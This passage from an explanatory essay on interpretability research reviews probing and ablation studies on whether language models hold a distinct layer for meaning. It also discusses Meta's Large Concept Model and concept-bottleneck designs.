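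Computer programs allow a much stricter definition of "the same meaning", because we can run two programs to check that they do the same thing. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) call a layer a "concept layer" if programs that do the same thing have similar vectors there and a linear probe cannot easily recover grammatical details, such as whether a token belongs to a loop or a function definition.

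They tested the first condition in two ways. They replaced the variable names in programs with random strings, keeping only the programs that still passed their tests, and they compared solutions to the same problem in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers with high similarity | Layer where the grammar probe did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 to 15 | 9 |
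| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | 31 to 43 | 36 |

In both models, the probe did well in the first layers, worst in the middle, and better again towards the end, where the model has to write correct code. The middle layers are as close to a concept layer as one could expect in an ordinary transformer, though they form a band rather than a single layer.

The similarity figures need some caution because Yin and colleagues did not subtract the similarity between unrelated programs, and Ethayarajh's results for GPT-2 showed that even random words can have very similar vectors. Similarity was also fairly high in the early layers, where grammar was easy to read, so the boundaries of the band depend largely on the grammar probe. A representation can preserve both meaning and grammar. DeepSeek-V3 seems to do this, since the similarity due to grammar stayed high at all depths.

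Yin and colleagues also looked for neurons that matter for only one programming language. They set those neurons to zero and measured how often at least one of three attempts at a problem succeeded. Zeroing 315 neurons linked to Go reduced Llama's success rate in Go from 35 to 4 per cent but hardly affected Python. The neurons were not always so specific to one language, since zeroing the Python neurons reduced success in JavaScript from 41 to 9 per cent. Another set of about 12,000 neurons mattered for every language, and the model solved no problems without it.

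The model's total failure when these 12,000 neurons are zeroed is only weak evidence that they are concept neurons for programming. The model would also fail completely if they did something that any output requires, such as keeping track of position. Zeroing the same number of random neurons also reduced success to between 8 and 21 per cent.

### Different kinds of meaning at different depths

If a model had one concept layer, different aspects of meaning should be easiest to find at the same depth. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested this by training probes on every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers:

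| What the probe had to identify | Example | Layers where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one thing | Whether an apple is edible | 2 to 7 |
| A relation between two things | Whether a church and an organ are related | 8 to 12 |
| An analogy between two pairs | Whether a seed is to a tree as an egg is to a chicken | 10 to 15 |

The order makes sense because a model needs some information about churches and organs before it can relate them. But it means the best depth for finding a concept depends on what one wants to know about it.

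The pattern was less orderly in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Relations and analogies were easiest to detect around layers 12 to 16, harder after that, and easier again around layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that the model may move back and forth between levels of abstraction, or that several hierarchies may run in parallel. A probe can also become less accurate because the model has changed the form of the information without losing it, so we can't tell from the dip alone which explanation is right.

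When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the phrase and probed the last word of the filler, the best layers were deeper in the network. The depth at which a probe works best therefore also depends partly on how far information has had to travel, whatever kind of information it is.

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the abstracts of scientific papers from six fields. In each layer, they tested whether a flat boundary could separate the vectors for one field from those for another. These broad topics were generally easier to separate towards the last layers. Most pairs of fields could still be separated well after the researchers masked about half of the words, starting with the rarest and most technical, so the result did not depend on a few terms such as "quark".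 For computer science and electrical engineering, the boundary failed after they masked only 10 per cent.

Information about a topic can be useful up to the final layer because the topic affects which words are likely to come next. A sentence's exact meaning may matter less at that point than the next word. Saglam and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a peak for paraphrases in the middle layers, but they rule out that all semantic information appears at one depth and then disappears.

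Each block adds to the residual stream, so information about meaning can build up gradually and remain available alongside information about grammar and individual words. The design doesn't force the model to finish one stage before starting the next. The middle layers of many models seem to depend more on meaning than the first layers do, but nobody has found a point where the model switches from representing words to representing concepts.

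### Whether meaning depends on form

He, Nie and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion closer to the critics' position in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*. They trained probes on six models, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, to tell good sentences from bad ones. The sentences came in pairs. Some pairs differed in grammar, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and others in whether they made sense, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

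In all the models, the probes scored higher on grammar than on meaning, and they reached 95 per cent of their best score in earlier layers for grammar than for meaning. He and colleagues then compared English with Chinese and German versions of the sentences about meaning. The scores for meaning rose and fell with the scores for grammar, and a linear fit accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.48). If the models had concepts independent of language, one might expect similar scores for meaning in all three languages. He and colleagues infer that the models' grasp of meaning probably depends on statistical patterns of form.

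A simpler explanation for the correlation is that these models had much more training text in English than in German, and more text would improve both scores even if neither depended on the other. The two scores also weren't always similar, since the Llama models did well on Chinese grammar but poorly on Chinese meaning. He et al. acknowledge that very long sentences in their German grammar set may have lowered the German grammar scores, and that larger models might behave differently.

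The meaning task is also harder than the grammar task. A few rules cover most of the grammatical errors, whereas the sentences about meaning involve 521 concepts and 3,592 properties, and a probe has to find a single direction that separates the sensible sentences from all the others. A model might represent whisks well and still not mark every true sentence about them in the same way. The probes did much better when the wrong concept was random than when it was similar to the right one, as one would expect if the models' representations are informative but not very precise.

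He and colleagues tested something different from what Dumas and colleagues tested. Someone who has just started learning German may not notice that a German sentence about a whisk is absurd, even though they have only one concept of a whisk. Similarly, a model can have a shared representation for "lemon" but be worse at reaching it, or at using information about lemons, in a language it has rarely encountered. He and colleagues' study still counts against the idea that models handle meaning equally well in every language.

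### Models with a concept level by design

Some developers have built a separate level for meaning into a language model. The best-known example is Meta's Large Concept Model from 2024, which predicts sentences instead of tokens. One network, the encoder, turns each sentence into a vector. A second network uses the vectors so far to predict the vector of the next sentence. A third, the decoder, turns that vector back into words. Because the encoder gives translations similar vectors, the second network can work the same way in any language, and the decoder can produce the output in a different language from the input. The second network also makes far fewer predictions than a model that predicts tokens, since it makes only one per sentence.

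A model trained to predict a vector for the whole next sentence can end up predicting an average of the possible sentences. Suppose that a story is equally likely to continue with "The boat sank" or "The boat reached the shore", and that their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If training penalises the squared distance to the correct vector, predicting either sentence gives an average penalty of 1, because the squared distance is 0 half of the time and 2 otherwise. Predicting the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives a penalty of only 0.5. The best prediction therefore corresponds to neither sentence, and the decoder may turn it into nonsense. A model that predicts tokens avoids this because it can give both continuations a probability and then pick one. Meta's researchers also tried methods that generate one of the possible vectors instead of their average.

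In this model, "concept" means the content of a whole sentence. No part of the model is reserved for riversides or violins, and finding out how its vectors represent them would require the same probes and interventions as in any other model.

Concept-bottleneck models are closer to what critics have in mind. Their developers choose a list of concepts in advance and assign each one to a unit in a particular layer. Training then minimises

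loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (cₖ − labelₖ)²

where cₖ is the value of unit k and labelₖ indicates whether concept k is present in the text. The layers after the bottleneck receive only these values, so a developer can see which concepts contributed to an output and change it by changing a unit.

The drawback is that later layers receive only the information carried by the listed concepts. If the list contains "riverside" but not "harbour", those layers cannot distinguish the two unless another unit happens to help. A short list may be enough for a system that only sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A model that writes about any subject needs far more concepts than people could label, so designers often add unlabelled units. The model can use these for whatever the list lacks, but then the labelled units no longer explain everything it does.

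A label also doesn't guarantee that a unit represents the concept. If most of the training texts labelled "riverside" contain the word "bank", the unit may learn to detect the word instead. A labelled unit would need to pass the same tests as a neuron in an ordinary model.

If the critics' claim is about architecture, these designs are exceptions, since their developers reserve part of the model for meaning. They don't show that other models lack such a level. Developers may add one because they want to know where to find a concept and how to change it, which is difficult in an ordinary transformer even if the concept is there. Training also gave Llama 3.1 8B a small group of neurons that it relies on for addition, though nobody designed them for that. The encoder in Meta's model is itself a transformer, whose layers learned from examples to give similar vectors to sentences with the same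 meaning.
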